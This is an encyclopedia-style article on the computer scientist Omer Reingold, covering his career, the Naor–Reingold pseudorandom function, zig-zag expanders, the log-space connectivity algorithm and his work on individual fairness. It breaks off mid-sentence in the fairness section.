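# Omer Reingold: from pseudorandomness to algorithmic fairness

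## Education, posts and doctoral work

Omer Reingold is an Israeli theoretical computer scientist and the Rajeev Motwani Professor of Computer Science at Stanford University. Much of his research concerns whether an algorithm that flips coins can do anything that an equally efficient algorithm without coins cannot. His best-known result is a proof that a computer can use very little memory and no randomness to decide whether two points of a network are connected. Since the early 2010s he has also worked on fairness in algorithms that make decisions about people. He brought to that subject an approach from his earlier work, judging an object by whether any efficient test can tell it from an ideal one.

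### Career

Reingold studied mathematics and computer science as an undergraduate in Israel. He told The Stanford Daily's *Fresh Faculty* (2016) that he had planned on mathematics, but the computer science courses gave him the feeling of doing real research much sooner. He did not name the university in that interview. *Omer Reingold*, a profile on the aggregator Academic Influence, lists Tel Aviv University without citing a source, so this detail is less certain than the rest.

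Reingold earned his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot under the cryptographer Moni Naor. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Omer Reingold* dates the degree to 1998, but his archived thesis, *Pseudo-Random Synthesizers, Functions and Permutations*, is dated 1999. He stayed at Weizmann as a postdoctoral researcher, worked at AT&T Labs from 1999 to 2004, and was a visiting member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. These details come from ACM's *Best Young Computer Professional Honored with Grace Murray Hopper Award* (2006), the press release announcing his prize for the connectivity result.

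In 2004 he returned to Weizmann as a faculty member, and his posts overlap from then on. DeepAI's *Omer Reingold* lists him at Weizmann until 2015, at Microsoft Research Silicon Valley from 2009 to 2014, visiting Stanford in 2014 and 2015, and at Samsung Research America in 2015 and 2016. DeepAI is another aggregator, but other evidence fits these dates. Reingold speaks of five years at Microsoft, and the 2014 list of fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives his affiliation as both Weizmann and Stanford. The profile also lists him as a full professor from 2004, which looks wrong because an early version of his Weizmann page, *Omer Reingold*, shows him in the Walter and Elise Haas Career Development Chair, the kind of chair that usually goes to junior faculty. By December 2016 he was at Stanford, where The Stanford Daily introduced him as the newest member of the theory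 group.

Reingold won the 2009 Gödel Prize, like the Hopper Award, for his work on graphs. The US–Israel Binational Science Foundation gave him its Pazy Memorial Award the same year, as Weizmann Wonder Wander's *Prof. Omer Reingold* (2009) reported. ACM made him a fellow in 2014 for "contributions to the study of pseudorandomness, derandomization and cryptography", according to the citation reproduced by SIGGRAPH, its computer graphics group. His Stanford University profile, *Omer Reingold*, lists the Motwani chair.

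### The closing of the Microsoft laboratory

Microsoft Research Silicon Valley was a corporate laboratory run much like a university department. Researchers chose their own problems, published, and moved between fields. Roy Levin and Mike Schroeder founded the lab on principles they had learned from Bob Taylor, their boss at Xerox PARC and at the Systems Research Center of the computer maker DEC. A former intern, commenting on Reingold's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab*, recalled spending the summer of 2002 at the lab with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, trying to work out what confidentiality in a statistical database could mean. A few years later, that work led to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic reveals almost nothing about any one person.

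On Thursday 18 September 2014, Microsoft called nearly everyone at the lab to a short meeting and closed the lab immediately. Staff had until the end of the weekend to clear their offices. Two months later Reingold published an argument about the decision. He rejected the idea that the lab had lacked impact, since Microsoft had rated these researchers highly in its regular evaluations until it let competitors hire them. He speculated, and said he was speculating, that Microsoft Research was changing character and, as a signal, had closed the lab that best represented its old character. A reader suggested that management had to cut five percent and preferred closing one lab to trimming all of them. Reingold replied that managers who appreciated the lab would not have done that, which is compatible with the reader's explanation.

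Reingold saw the purpose of an academic-style lab as giving able people freedom and time for long-term work, keeping them in the wider scientific community, and letting useful results follow. He did not think every company needed such a lab, and asked only that companies be honest with recruits about which kind of research organisation they run. Where the Silicon Valley lab fell short of its potential impact, he blamed some of Microsoft's product groups, whose incentives did not always reward innovation.

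His view of job security came partly from AT&T, where he had seen an earlier research organisation collapse. The people doing excellent applied work lost their jobs first, because the company had changed its business and no longer needed that work. He concluded that being useful to an employer is poor protection, and that industrial researchers can secure only their ability to find the next job. Reingold advised them to stay visible outside the company through papers, open-source code or projects that outsiders understand.

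One commenter thought the claims about impact naive, arguing that a former employee could not measure the impact of research precisely if chief executives, hiring committees and department heads cannot. When another reader asked for a concrete case, Reingold granted that impact is not always easy to count in dollars, but gave an example. Parikshit Gopalan, Sergey Yekhanin and others had designed codes that let Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, store data with less redundancy and no loss of reliability, and one can compare the running costs of the two methods. He could not disclose the sums, but another commenter pointed to a project member's home page that put the savings in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This comparison answers the sceptical commenter for storage codes, but not for a definition such as differential privacy, which has no second method to compare costs with.

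Reingold started the group blog Windows on Theory while at the lab, to share the excitement of working among its young theorists. He also launched a series of "research-life stories" on the blog, in which scientists describe the uncertainty of a research career and the tension between collaboration and competition. He returned to the theme in a 2022 essay, listed in dblp as *Bringing Research-Life to Centerstage*. At Stanford he teaches theory and a course in playback theatre, in which audience members tell stories from their own lives and actors perform them. He took up the form at Weizmann.

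### Pseudorandomness and derandomization

Programs use random choices to sample data, search, choose secret keys and route traffic. Reingold notes in a later version of the Weizmann page that nobody knows how much of this randomness is necessary. The main approach to the problem is to build things that look random from little or no randomness, and the theory depends on an exact definition of "look random".

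Two sources of data, X and Y, are computationally indistinguishable if every test D within a set computing budget outputs 1 with almost the same probability on a sample from X as on a sample from Y. A test here is any algorithm that reads a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Cryptographers usually limit tests to polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, and require the gap between the two probabilities to shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A source is pseudorandom if a fixed procedure produces it from a little randomness and no test of the chosen class can distinguish it from a truly random source.

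The limit on the test's running time is essential. Suppose a generator stretches a seed of 100 random bits into 200 bits. It can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so a test with unlimited time could list all its outputs and check whether a given string is among them, but a realistic test cannot get through that many.

Derandomization means replacing an algorithm that uses random choices with one that uses none and needs little more time or memory. A good generator gives a direct way to do this. If an algorithm answers yes or no and errs on at most a third of all possible sequences of coin flips, one can run it on the generator's output for every possible seed and take the majority answer. The majority is right because an algorithm that erred much more often on these outputs than on true coin flips would itself be a test that tells the two apart, and the generator was built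 to defeat tests of that kind. This method takes one run per seed, which is acceptable when the seed is short. A seed of about log n bits requires only about n runs. Reingold was particularly interested in whether coin flips can substantially reduce the memory a problem needs.

### The thesis and the Naor–Reingold function

Reingold's doctoral work is in cryptography and aims to produce a very large amount of random-looking data from a short secret key. A pseudorandom function is in effect a very large lookup table determined by such a key. A test can look up the entries at any inputs, and must then determine whether they come from the keyed function or from a table of truly random entries. Two people who share the key can use the function to encrypt messages, authenticate them and identify themselves to each other.

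Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in 1986. Their construction starts with the key and applies a generator that doubles its length, keeps the left half if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and repeats this for each further bit. The construction is sound but sequential, since each step needs the output of the previous one. In his thesis, Reingold sought to compute such functions in parallel. His first tool was the pseudorandom synthesizer, a function of two arguments whose values on all pairs from two lists of random inputs look like independent random values. Combining synthesizers in a tree gave the first parallel pseudorandom functions based on a computational hardness assumption, and the first alternative to the 1986 design. The thesis also simplified Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff's method for turning pseudorandom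 functions into pseudorandom permutations, the reversible kind that a block cipher needs. Their method used four rounds of scrambling, each with a call to a pseudorandom function. Reingold showed that two rounds are enough if they are preceded and followed by a much weaker kind of random permutation that needs less computation.

The most durable part is a formula that fits on one line, which Naor and Reingold (1997), in *Number-theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-random Functions*, first published. Take a large prime P, a large prime Q that divides P − 1, and a number g of order Q, which means that the powers of g modulo P repeat after exactly Q steps. The secret part of the key is a list of random exponents a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, each between 0 and Q − 1. On an input of n bits x₁x₂…xₙ, the function is

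f(x) = g^(a₀ · product of those aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1) mod P.

Each input bit determines whether one secret exponent is included in a product that always includes a₀. Suppose P = 23 and g = 2, which has order 11 because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1 on division by 23. Suppose also that a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 5 and a₃ = 4. The input 101 selects a₁ and a₃, so the exponent is 3 · 2 · 4 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11, and the output is 2² = 4. The input 111 selects a₁, a₂ and a₃, so the exponent is 3 · 2 · 5 · 4 = 120, which is 10 modulo 11, and the output is 12, the remainder when 2¹⁰ = 1024 is divided by 23.

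Numbers this small give no security. An attacker who asks for the input 000 gets 8, which is 2³, and learns that a₀ = 3. The input 100 gives 18, which is 2⁶, and dividing 6 by 3 gives a₁ = 2. Two more queries reveal the rest of the key. At realistic sizes, no known method recovers the exponent in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

The proof of security needs a stronger assumption, called the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm given g, gᵃ and gᵇ for random secret a and b can tell gᵃᵇ from gᶜ, where c is random and unrelated, noticeably better than by guessing. The assumption would be false if the powers of g ran through all the nonzero numbers modulo P, because it is easy to check whether a number is a square modulo P, and gᵃᵇ is a square whenever gᵃ or gᵇ is. Restricting g to prime order prevents this check from distinguishing gᵃᵇ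 from gᶜ.

In the 2004 journal version, Naor and Reingold describe the assumption as relatively new and call for more study of it. They prove that, for any fixed P and Q, an algorithm that does even slightly better than guessing on random instances can be turned into one that is almost always right on every instance. The problem is therefore either hard on average or easy everywhere, which rules out the possibility that only unlucky keys are weak. In case the assumption fails, they also give a similar function whose security follows from the hardness of factoring certain large numbers. A large quantum computer could break both functions using Shor's algorithm.

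The proof closely follows the 1986 construction. Reading an input bit either leaves the current value alone or raises it to the next secret exponent, and under the assumption the two possible results look like an unrelated random pair. The proof replaces one level at a time with true randomness, turning the real function into a random table in n steps. Anyone who could distinguish the function from the table with advantage ε could therefore break the assumption with advantage ε/n, however many queries they had made. Naor and Reingold point out that the guarantees of the earlier constructions weakened as the number of queries grew.

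The function can be computed quickly in parallel because multiplication can be done in any order. A circuit can multiply the selected exponents in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. If g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on are stored in advance, the final power of g is also a product. In the toy case, the exponent 10 is 8 + 2, and 2⁸ and 2² are 3 and 4 modulo 23, whose product is again 12. The whole computation therefore consists of two products of selected numbers. Earlier results on arithmetic circuits place it in the class TC⁰, which consists of circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Five layers are enough, and Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later reduced the number to four and showed that two are too few. The circuits are very large and need heavy preprocessing, so this extreme form of parallelism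 matters more to theory than to hardware. The ordinary sequential computation takes about as much work as two modular exponentiations, which was practical enough for Mike Langberg to implement in 1998.

The shallow circuits for Naor and Reingold's function had two negative consequences for theory. Leslie Valiant had observed that no efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions that contains pseudorandom ones, even if the algorithm can choose its own examples, because successful prediction would distinguish the function from a random table. So if the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn circuits of even a small fixed depth in general. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich had shown that pseudorandom functions also obstruct proofs. If a class of circuits can compute sufficiently secure ones, a broad family of arguments, including the techniques known at the time, cannot establish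 that the class is weaker than general circuits of polynomial size. Naor and Reingold's function extended that barrier down to TC⁰, provided that factoring is hard enough.

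## The zig-zag product and connectivity in logarithmic space

Reingold's best-known work concerns graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In 2000, while at AT&T Labs, he worked with Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson on a new way to build expander graphs. Four years later he used the same operations to show that a deterministic algorithm can explore any graph with very little memory.

### Expander graphs

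An expander is a graph with few edges per node, but it is so well connected that a random walk soon reaches every part of it. Suppose a graph has N nodes and degree D, meaning D edges at each node, and each step of the walk follows one of those edges at random. The probabilities of moving from each node to each other node form an N-by-N matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1. Let λ be the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Each step multiplies the distance between the walk's probability distribution and the uniform one by at most λ, so a smaller λ means faster convergence. In *Entropy waves, the zig-zag graph product, and new constant-degree expanders*, Reingold, Vadhan and Wigderson write (N, D, λ)-graph for a graph whose second eigenvalue is at most λ.

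A triangle is a (3, 2, 1/2)-graph. A walker who starts at one corner has probabilities 1, 0 and 0, which differ from the uniform value by 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. After one step the probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the differences are −1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, half as large. A cycle of 101 nodes also has degree 2, but its λ is about 0.9995, and a walk there can take more than 1,400 steps to halve the distance from uniform.

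The aim is an infinite family of graphs with a fixed degree and λ below a fixed number smaller than 1. Mark Pinsker showed in 1973 that almost every graph of degree 3 expands well. But most applications need an explicit graph, in which a fast procedure computes a node's neighbours from its name. Grigory Margulis gave the first explicit family the same year, and others followed. These graphs are easy to describe, but the proofs that they expand often rely on deep mathematics and give little idea of why they do. Reingold and his co-authors wanted a construction with an intuitive proof.

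### The zig-zag product

One simple way to improve a graph's expansion is to square it, drawing a new edge for every path of two steps. This turns an (N, D, λ)-graph into an (N, D², λ²)-graph. A random walk then mixes faster, but the degree grows with every squaring, so the construction also needs an operation that reduces the degree without losing much expansion.

The zig-zag product does this by combining a large graph with a small one. Suppose the large graph has N₁ nodes, degree D₁ and second eigenvalue λ₁. The small graph must have exactly D₁ nodes, and it has a lower degree D₂ and second eigenvalue λ₂. Each node v of the large graph becomes a cloud of D₁ nodes, one for each edge at v, and the small graph supplies the connections within every cloud. One edge of the product consists of three moves:

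1. a small step within the cloud, along an edge of the small graph;
2. a big step to another cloud, along the edge of the large graph that corresponds to the walker's present position in the cloud;
3. a small step within the new cloud.

For example, a walker at position 2 in v's cloud might first move to position 3. The big step then follows v's third edge. If this edge leads to w and is the first edge in w's numbering, the walker arrives at position 1 in w's cloud, and a last small step might lead to position 4. The walker chooses among D₂ edges in each of the two small steps and has no choice in the big step, so the product has degree D₂². It has N₁ · D₁ nodes.

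Both small steps are necessary because each helps where the other may fail. If the walker's position within the cloud is far from random, the first small step makes it more random. The later moves cannot undo this gain, because the big step only rearranges the nodes and the last small step is a random step on a regular graph. If the position is already uniformly random, the first small step adds nothing, but the big step then follows a random edge of the large graph and makes the walker's cloud more random. Since a rearrangement creates no randomness, the position within the cloud must have become less random, and the last small step can make it more random again. Without the first small step, the last one could be useless to a walker whose starting position had little randomness, because the big step might already have made the new position random.

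The proof turns these two cases into algebra. Take a vector of length 1 that represents a deviation from the uniform distribution. Split it into a part that is constant within each cloud, of length p, and a part that sums to zero within each cloud, of length q, so that p² + q² = 1. A small step leaves the constant part alone and multiplies the length of the other by at most λ₂. On the constant part, the big step acts like a random step in the large graph, which brings in λ₁. Together these facts bound the second eigenvalue of the product by

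λ₁p² + 2λ₂pq + λ₂²q² ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₂².

The inequality holds because p², 2pq and q² are each at most 1.

### Building expanders of unlimited size

The construction starts from a single small graph H with D⁴ nodes, degree D and λ = 1/5. Because the size of H is fixed, a computer can find it by exhaustive search. The first graph in the sequence, G₁, is H squared, and each later graph is the zig-zag product of the previous graph's square with H.

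Suppose the current graph has degree D² and λ at most 2/5. Squaring raises the degree to D⁴, which is exactly the number of nodes in H, and lowers λ to at most 4/25. The product with H then brings the degree back to D² and gives a new λ of at most

4/25 + 1/5 + 1/25 = 10/25 = 2/5.

The new graph therefore satisfies the same conditions as the old one but has D⁴ times as many nodes. The bound on λ rises at first and then levels off:

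| Graph | Nodes | Degree | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | D⁴ | D² | 0.040 |
| G₂ | D⁸ | D² | 0.242 |
| G₃ | D¹² | D² | 0.298 |
| G₄ | D¹⁶ | D² | 0.329 |

Later bounds approach 2/5 but never pass it, so the graphs grow without end and remain expanders.

This simple version is slow because finding a neighbour in one graph requires two look-ups in the previous graph, each of which requires two more, so the total time grows as a power of the number of nodes. Reingold and colleagues add another standard operation, the tensor product, which makes the graphs grow much faster, so the construction needs far fewer levels. The time then grows only as a power of the length of a node's name. A direct implementation produces graphs of degree somewhat under 1,000, and one more zig-zag product, with a cycle, reduces the degree to 4.

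For a given degree, the zig-zag expanders have a larger λ than the best algebraic ones. The smallest possible λ for large graphs of degree D is about 2/√D, and some algebraic constructions reach it. The basic zig-zag construction gives a λ of order 1/D^(1/4), and a variant improves this to 1/D^(1/3).

The idea came from work on extractors, procedures that turn a flawed source of randomness into nearly uniform bits. In an earlier paper, Ran Raz and Reingold developed ways to save the randomness that such a procedure leaves unused. For a walk on a graph, the unused randomness is in the label of the edge just taken, so the product records that label as a position in the cloud. Wigderson, with Noga Alon and Alexander Lubotzky, later found that the zig-zag product generalises the semidirect product, a standard way of combining two groups in algebra. They used this to construct a family of groups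 that gives expanders with one fixed-size set of generators but not with another.

### Finding a path with little memory

The connectivity problem is to decide whether a path joins two nodes, s and t, in an undirected graph, where every edge works in both directions. Ordinary search solves this quickly by marking each node it visits, but it may need a million marks for a graph with a million nodes. The name of one node in that graph takes only about 20 bits. Logarithmic space, or L, is the class of problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve while storing only a fixed number of such names, however large the graph. The algorithm can reread the input but cannot write on it.

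A randomized algorithm can solve the problem with this much memory. In 1979 Romas Aleliunas, Richard Karp, Richard Lipton, László Lovász and Charles Rackoff proved that a random walk on any connected undirected graph visits every node within a number of steps polynomial in N. An algorithm can therefore walk at random from s and answer yes if it reaches t. It has to remember only its current node and a step counter. Its only possible error is a small chance of answering no when s and t are connected. Problems that algorithms of this kind can solve in logarithmic memory and polynomial time form the class RL.

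Deterministic algorithms needed more memory. Walter Savitch's 1970 method looks for a midpoint of the path, then for the midpoints of both halves, and so on. It stores a node name at each of about log N levels, so it uses memory proportional to (log N)². Noam Nisan, Endre Szemerédi and Wigderson reduced the exponent from 2 to 3/2, and Roy Armoni, Amnon Ta-Shma, Wigderson and Shiyu Zhou reduced it to 4/3. On 10 November 2004, Reingold released *Undirected ST-Connectivity in Log-Space*, which gave an algorithm with exponent 1, the best possible. Vladimir Trifonov independently found a deterministic algorithm that uses memory proportional to log N · log log N, and presented it at the same 2005 conference as Reingold's.

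### Reingold's algorithm

Connectivity is easy on an expander of fixed degree. The set of nodes within a given distance of s grows by a constant factor with each step until it covers more than half the graph, and so does the set around t. The two sets must then overlap, so a path of length proportional to log N joins s to t. An algorithm can try every path of that length from s, because a fixed degree leaves only polynomially many of them and a list of edge labels describes each one. Reingold (2008), in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space*, reduces the general problem to this case by turning every connected part of the graph into an expander.

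The algorithm first makes the graph regular. It replaces each node v with a cycle of N nodes, one for each possible neighbour w. If the original graph has an edge between v and w, the algorithm joins the node for w in v's cycle to the node for v in w's cycle. It then adds loops, edges from a node to itself, to give every node the same degree. The loops also ensure that walks are not forced to alternate forever between two halves of the graph. Two nodes of the original graph are connected exactly when their cycles are connected in the new graph.

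Every connected graph of this kind is an expander, though usually a very weak one. Its gap, 1 − λ, is at least 1/(DN²), where D is the degree and N is the number of nodes. The task is to widen this gap to a constant. Reingold uses a bound from the zig-zag paper, which shows that the product with a small graph H keeps at least a fraction ½(1 − λ(H)²) of the gap. This bound is sharper than λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₂², which exceeds 1 when λ₁ is so close to 1 and is therefore no help here.

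The small graph H in the algorithm has D¹⁶ nodes, degree D and λ = 1/2, so the fraction is 3/8. Each round takes the zig-zag product with H and then the eighth power, which has an edge for every path of eight steps. The product lowers the degree from D¹⁶ to D², and the power raises it back to D¹⁶. The product may reduce the gap to 3/8 of what it was, but the eighth power multiplies a small gap by almost eight, so a round roughly triples it. Reingold proves a slightly weaker statement, which is enough for the argument, that each round reduces λ at least as much as squaring would until λ is 1/2 or less. Reaching that point takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. Each round multiplies the number of nodes by the constant D¹⁶, so the final graph is only polynomially larger than the first. Neither operation joins separate parts of the graph, so the answer for s and t stays the same.

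The final graph would not fit in the available memory, so the algorithm never writes it down and computes a neighbour only when it needs one. To take a step in the graph after round i, it takes eight steps in the graph from round i − 1 and sixteen steps in H. These steps run one after another, so they can all use the same memory. The only additional storage is a counter for the current step and an edge label of fixed size. Each round therefore adds a constant number of bits, and all the rounds together add a constant multiple of log N. Savitch's algorithm also has about log N rounds but stores a whole node name for each. Researchers after Savitch saved memory by using fewer rounds, whereas Reingold kept the number of rounds and reduced the memory each one needs.

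Reingold's implementation keeps one set of variables for all levels and updates it in place. If each round were a separate program that called the previous one, every level would add a little bookkeeping, raising the total space to log N · log log N. The running time is polynomial but enormous. Each level makes eight recursive calls, so over the number of rounds that Reingold specifies, a single neighbour look-up takes on the order of N²⁴ operations. Reingold did not try to optimise the time, and Eyal Rozenman and Vadhan soon found a related algorithm that is much faster.

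The result covers many other problems because undirected connectivity is complete for the class SL, or symmetric logarithmic space. An algorithm that uses only logarithmic memory can rewrite any problem in SL as a connectivity question. One deterministic algorithm for connectivity therefore solves all of them, which proves SL = L. These problems include deciding whether one can draw a graph of bounded degree on paper without any edges crossing.

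The algorithm can also output a path, and it yields a fixed list of directions that leads a walker through every node of any connected graph of a given size. Each direction specifies which edge to take relative to the one just used. *A Logspace-Constructive Proof of L=SL* (2025) later proved the algorithm correct in VL, a formal theory that limits reasoning to concepts computable in logarithmic space.

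### RL versus L

SL = L makes one important randomized algorithm deterministic, but it does not settle whether randomness ever saves memory. Showing that it never does would require deterministic logarithmic-space algorithms for every problem in RL. A general randomized algorithm corresponds to a walk on a directed graph, because a computation usually cannot run backwards. Such a walk may take exponentially long to reach some nodes.

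In 2006, according to Reingold's summary, he, Luca Trevisan and Vadhan extended the algorithm to directed graphs in which every node has the same number of incoming and outgoing edges. They also constructed pseudorandom walks on such graphs, provided that no two edges entering a node carry the same label. Under this condition, following a given label from every node only rearranges the nodes, much like the big step of the zig-zag product. They then proved that pseudorandom walks for regular directed graphs with arbitrary labels would give RL = L. The condition on labels was therefore the remaining obstacle, at least for methods that use one generator for all algorithms.

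For general randomized algorithms, the best deterministic memory bound remained close to (log n)^(3/2), where n is the input length. Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou proved the (log n)^(3/2) bound in the 1990s, and William Hoza improved it in 2021 by only a factor of √(log log n).

An AI system settled the question in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including a proof that L = RL = BPL, where BPL is the class that allows a small chance of error on both yes and no answers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported the result the next morning in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). An unreleased internal OpenAI model produced the manuscripts, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release on Fortnow's website. OpenAI has also posted a proof written for the proof checker Lean, as Fortnow noted in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational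 Complexity, 2026). Since RL contains SL, Reingold's theorem is now a special case of this result.

Reingold wrote in 2008 that it was "quite plausible" that the techniques behind the connectivity algorithm could help prove RL = L. The 2026 proof has a similar outline but uses different tools. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the proof works on a matrix of transition probabilities between the states of a computation. Over about log n stages, it reduces the largest entries while at most doubling the number of active states each time. This resembles Reingold's slow improvement of λ with a constant growth in size. The expanders in the proof, however, come from the algebraic tradition that began with Margulis.

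The equality covers algorithms that flip a fresh coin whenever they need one and must store any result they reuse. A machine that can return to earlier flips without storing them might be more powerful. Cheng, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs*, show that this ability adds no power at logarithmic memory if the machine can read each random bit only a fixed number of times. For unlimited reads, they cite a proof by Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek that assumes a lower bound on circuit size.

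### The two prizes

Reingold received ACM's 2005 Grace Murray Hopper Award for his deterministic logarithmic-space algorithm for undirected connectivity. The 2009 Gödel Prize, for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science, went to both the zig-zag paper and the journal version of the connectivity paper. Reingold shared it with Vadhan and Wigderson.

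## The move to algorithmic fairness

Reingold came to fairness through work on privacy. In 2009 he co-wrote two papers on differential privacy. *Computational Differential Privacy*, with Ilya Mironov, Omkant Pandey and Salil Vadhan, relaxes the privacy guarantee to cover only adversaries with limited computing power, as cryptographers do when they define pseudorandomness. *On the Complexity of Differentially Private Data Release*, with Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Guy Rothblum and Vadhan, uses cryptography to show that some private data releases are possible in principle but would take too long to compute.

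Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, was Reingold's colleague at Microsoft's Silicon Valley lab. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork became interested in fairness in 2011 while looking for a new problem with a social purpose. Algorithms already chose which advertisements people saw, and Dwork expected them to influence loans and college admissions too. Dwork and Reingold worked on the problem with Moritz Hardt of IBM and with Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto, all three of whom visited the Microsoft lab during the project. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), the resulting paper, gave a mathematical definition of fair treatment for individuals. They presented it at a conference in 2012, the year later authors usually cite.

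In an August 2012 blog post, *Advanced Studies in Estate Management*, Reingold mentioned his recent interest in fairness. He wrote that fairness, like privacy, is a matter of social values, and illustrated this with a rule from the Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law. If one person claims all of a disputed $100 and another claims $50, the first receives the $50 that nobody else claims and the two split the rest equally, so they end up with $75 and $25. Dividing the money in proportion to their claims would give about $67 and $33, and mathematics alone does not determine which rule is fairer.

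In December 2016, Reingold told The Stanford Daily that his main recent interests included privacy and discrimination. Stanford University lists *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* among his 2019 publications. In 2020 he published *Through the Lens of a Passionate Theoretician*, an essay in Communications of the ACM on the implications of computing beyond digital computers.

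### Treating similar people similarly

The 2012 paper concerns classifiers, procedures that assign people to outcomes such as approval or refusal of a loan. A classifier may use chance, so it gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes. The definition also needs a similarity measure d, which assigns every pair of people a distance for the task at hand. In the simplest version, 0 means that two people are alike for this purpose and 1 means that they are entirely different. The classifier satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair x and y,

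D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between two distributions. One choice for D is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each outcome. With only two outcomes, this is simply the difference between the two approval probabilities.

Suppose two loan applicants, Ada and Ben, are at distance 0.1. If the lender approves Ada with probability 0.7, it must approve Ben with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. It cannot approve one for certain and refuse the other, because that would put their distributions at distance 1.

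Within these limits, the lender can pursue its own interests, which are described by a loss function. Suppose it loses 3 units if it refuses Ada, 1 if it approves Ben, and nothing for the opposite decisions. Without the fairness rule, the lender would approve Ada, refuse Ben and lose nothing. The rule allows it to approve both, losing 1 unit, or refuse both, losing 3. The allowed policy with the lowest expected loss, 0.9, is to approve Ada for certain and Ben with probability 0.9.

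For a larger population, the lowest-loss fair classifier can be found by solving a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each person, and every pair of people adds its own inequalities. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, but known algorithms solve such programs in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same outcome probabilities satisfies the rule. The program covers only the people in the data, so extending the classifier to newcomers is a separate problem.

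Dwork and colleagues assume that the company making the offers may not be trustworthy. In their main example, an advertising network sorted web users into 66 market segments, and the bank Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each user. Under their scheme, the network would run the classifier and the bank would supply only the loss function. If the bank then based its offers only on the segments, the offers would also satisfy the rule, because further processing cannot move two distributions farther apart. A regulator might set the similarity measure, or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and the public could inspect and challenge it.

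The definition generalises differential privacy, in which databases take the place of people and answers to a query take the place of decisions. The distance between two databases grows with the number of entries in which they differ. Databases that differ in one entry must produce almost the same distribution of answers, so an answer reveals little about that entry. This version compares probabilities by their ratio, so at distance 0.1 the probability of any outcome may differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.105. If Ada and Ben are at that distance and Ada's approval probability is 0.7, Ben's must lie between about 0.67 and 0.73, since the limit also applies to refusals.

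### Individuals and group averages

Group fairness requires some average to be equal across a few named groups. Dwork and colleagues examine one form, statistical parity, in which each outcome goes to the same share of every group. A clear advantage of parity is that an outcome gives no information about whether a person belongs to a group. Deleting group membership from the data does not achieve this, because other data, such as a long browsing history, may reveal it.

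The paper gives three cases in which parity holds but individuals fare badly. In one, the most talented members of a minority study engineering, while the most talented members of the majority study finance. An employer who recruits finance students from both groups in equal proportions will choose the wrong minority candidates. To avoid this, the employer has to know about the cultural difference. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that this knowledge is the "awareness" in the paper's title.

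A hostile employer could also interview equal shares of both groups but deliberately pick unqualified minority candidates, then use their poor performance to justify future discrimination. In the third case, an advertiser could show a product to minority members who are likely to want it and to majority members who are not. Equal shares of both groups see the advertisement, but a click is strong evidence that the person belongs to the minority.

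These cases show that parity is not enough, though it may still be desirable. Individual fairness rules out the hostile employer's scheme if the similarity measure places qualified people from both groups close together. It also limits the gap between group averages when the groups are similar. For example, if the members of two equal-sized groups can be paired, one from each group, so that the average distance within a pair is 0.05, the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 0.05. If the measure obeys the triangle inequality, the largest gap that a fair classifier can produce equals the smallest average distance over all pairings.

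When the groups are very different, the two kinds of fairness conflict. Consider 1,000 people, of whom 100 belong to a minority. Ninety minority members and 90 majority members have low credit scores, and everyone else has a high score. If a lender shows its better offer only to people with high scores, 10 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority see it. Individual fairness permits this if the measure puts high and low scorers far apart. But if the lender must treat people with the same score alike and also achieve parity, it has to give everyone the same chance of seeing the better offer, regardless of score.

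For such cases the paper proposes "fair affirmative action", which requires parity and keeps the similarity rule within each group but relaxes it between groups. An algorithm matches each minority member to a distribution over majority members, keeping the distances small while covering the whole majority evenly. The minority member then receives the same treatment, on average, as those matches. Dwork compared the result to Texas's policy of guaranteeing the top students from every high school a place at a state university.

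### The unknown similarity measure

The main objection to individual fairness is that nobody knows the right similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying access to one was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They noted that lenders and colleges already use rough measures, such as credit scores and combined grades and test results, and argued for making these public. Five years later, Dwork considered fairness much harder than privacy for this reason. An admissions officer may find two very different students equally desirable, and the measure has to capture that judgement. Dwork doubted that people could agree on who is similar to whom and expected any first attempt to be wrong, so the measure should be open to public argument.

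Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, address the practical side of the objection. A panel of experts scores a small random sample of pairs, and the learning algorithm never sees the rest of the measure. No algorithm can guarantee fairness for every pair from such a sample. The paper therefore asks for fairness on average over each set of pairs in a large collection C. For every set S in C, the classifier f must satisfy

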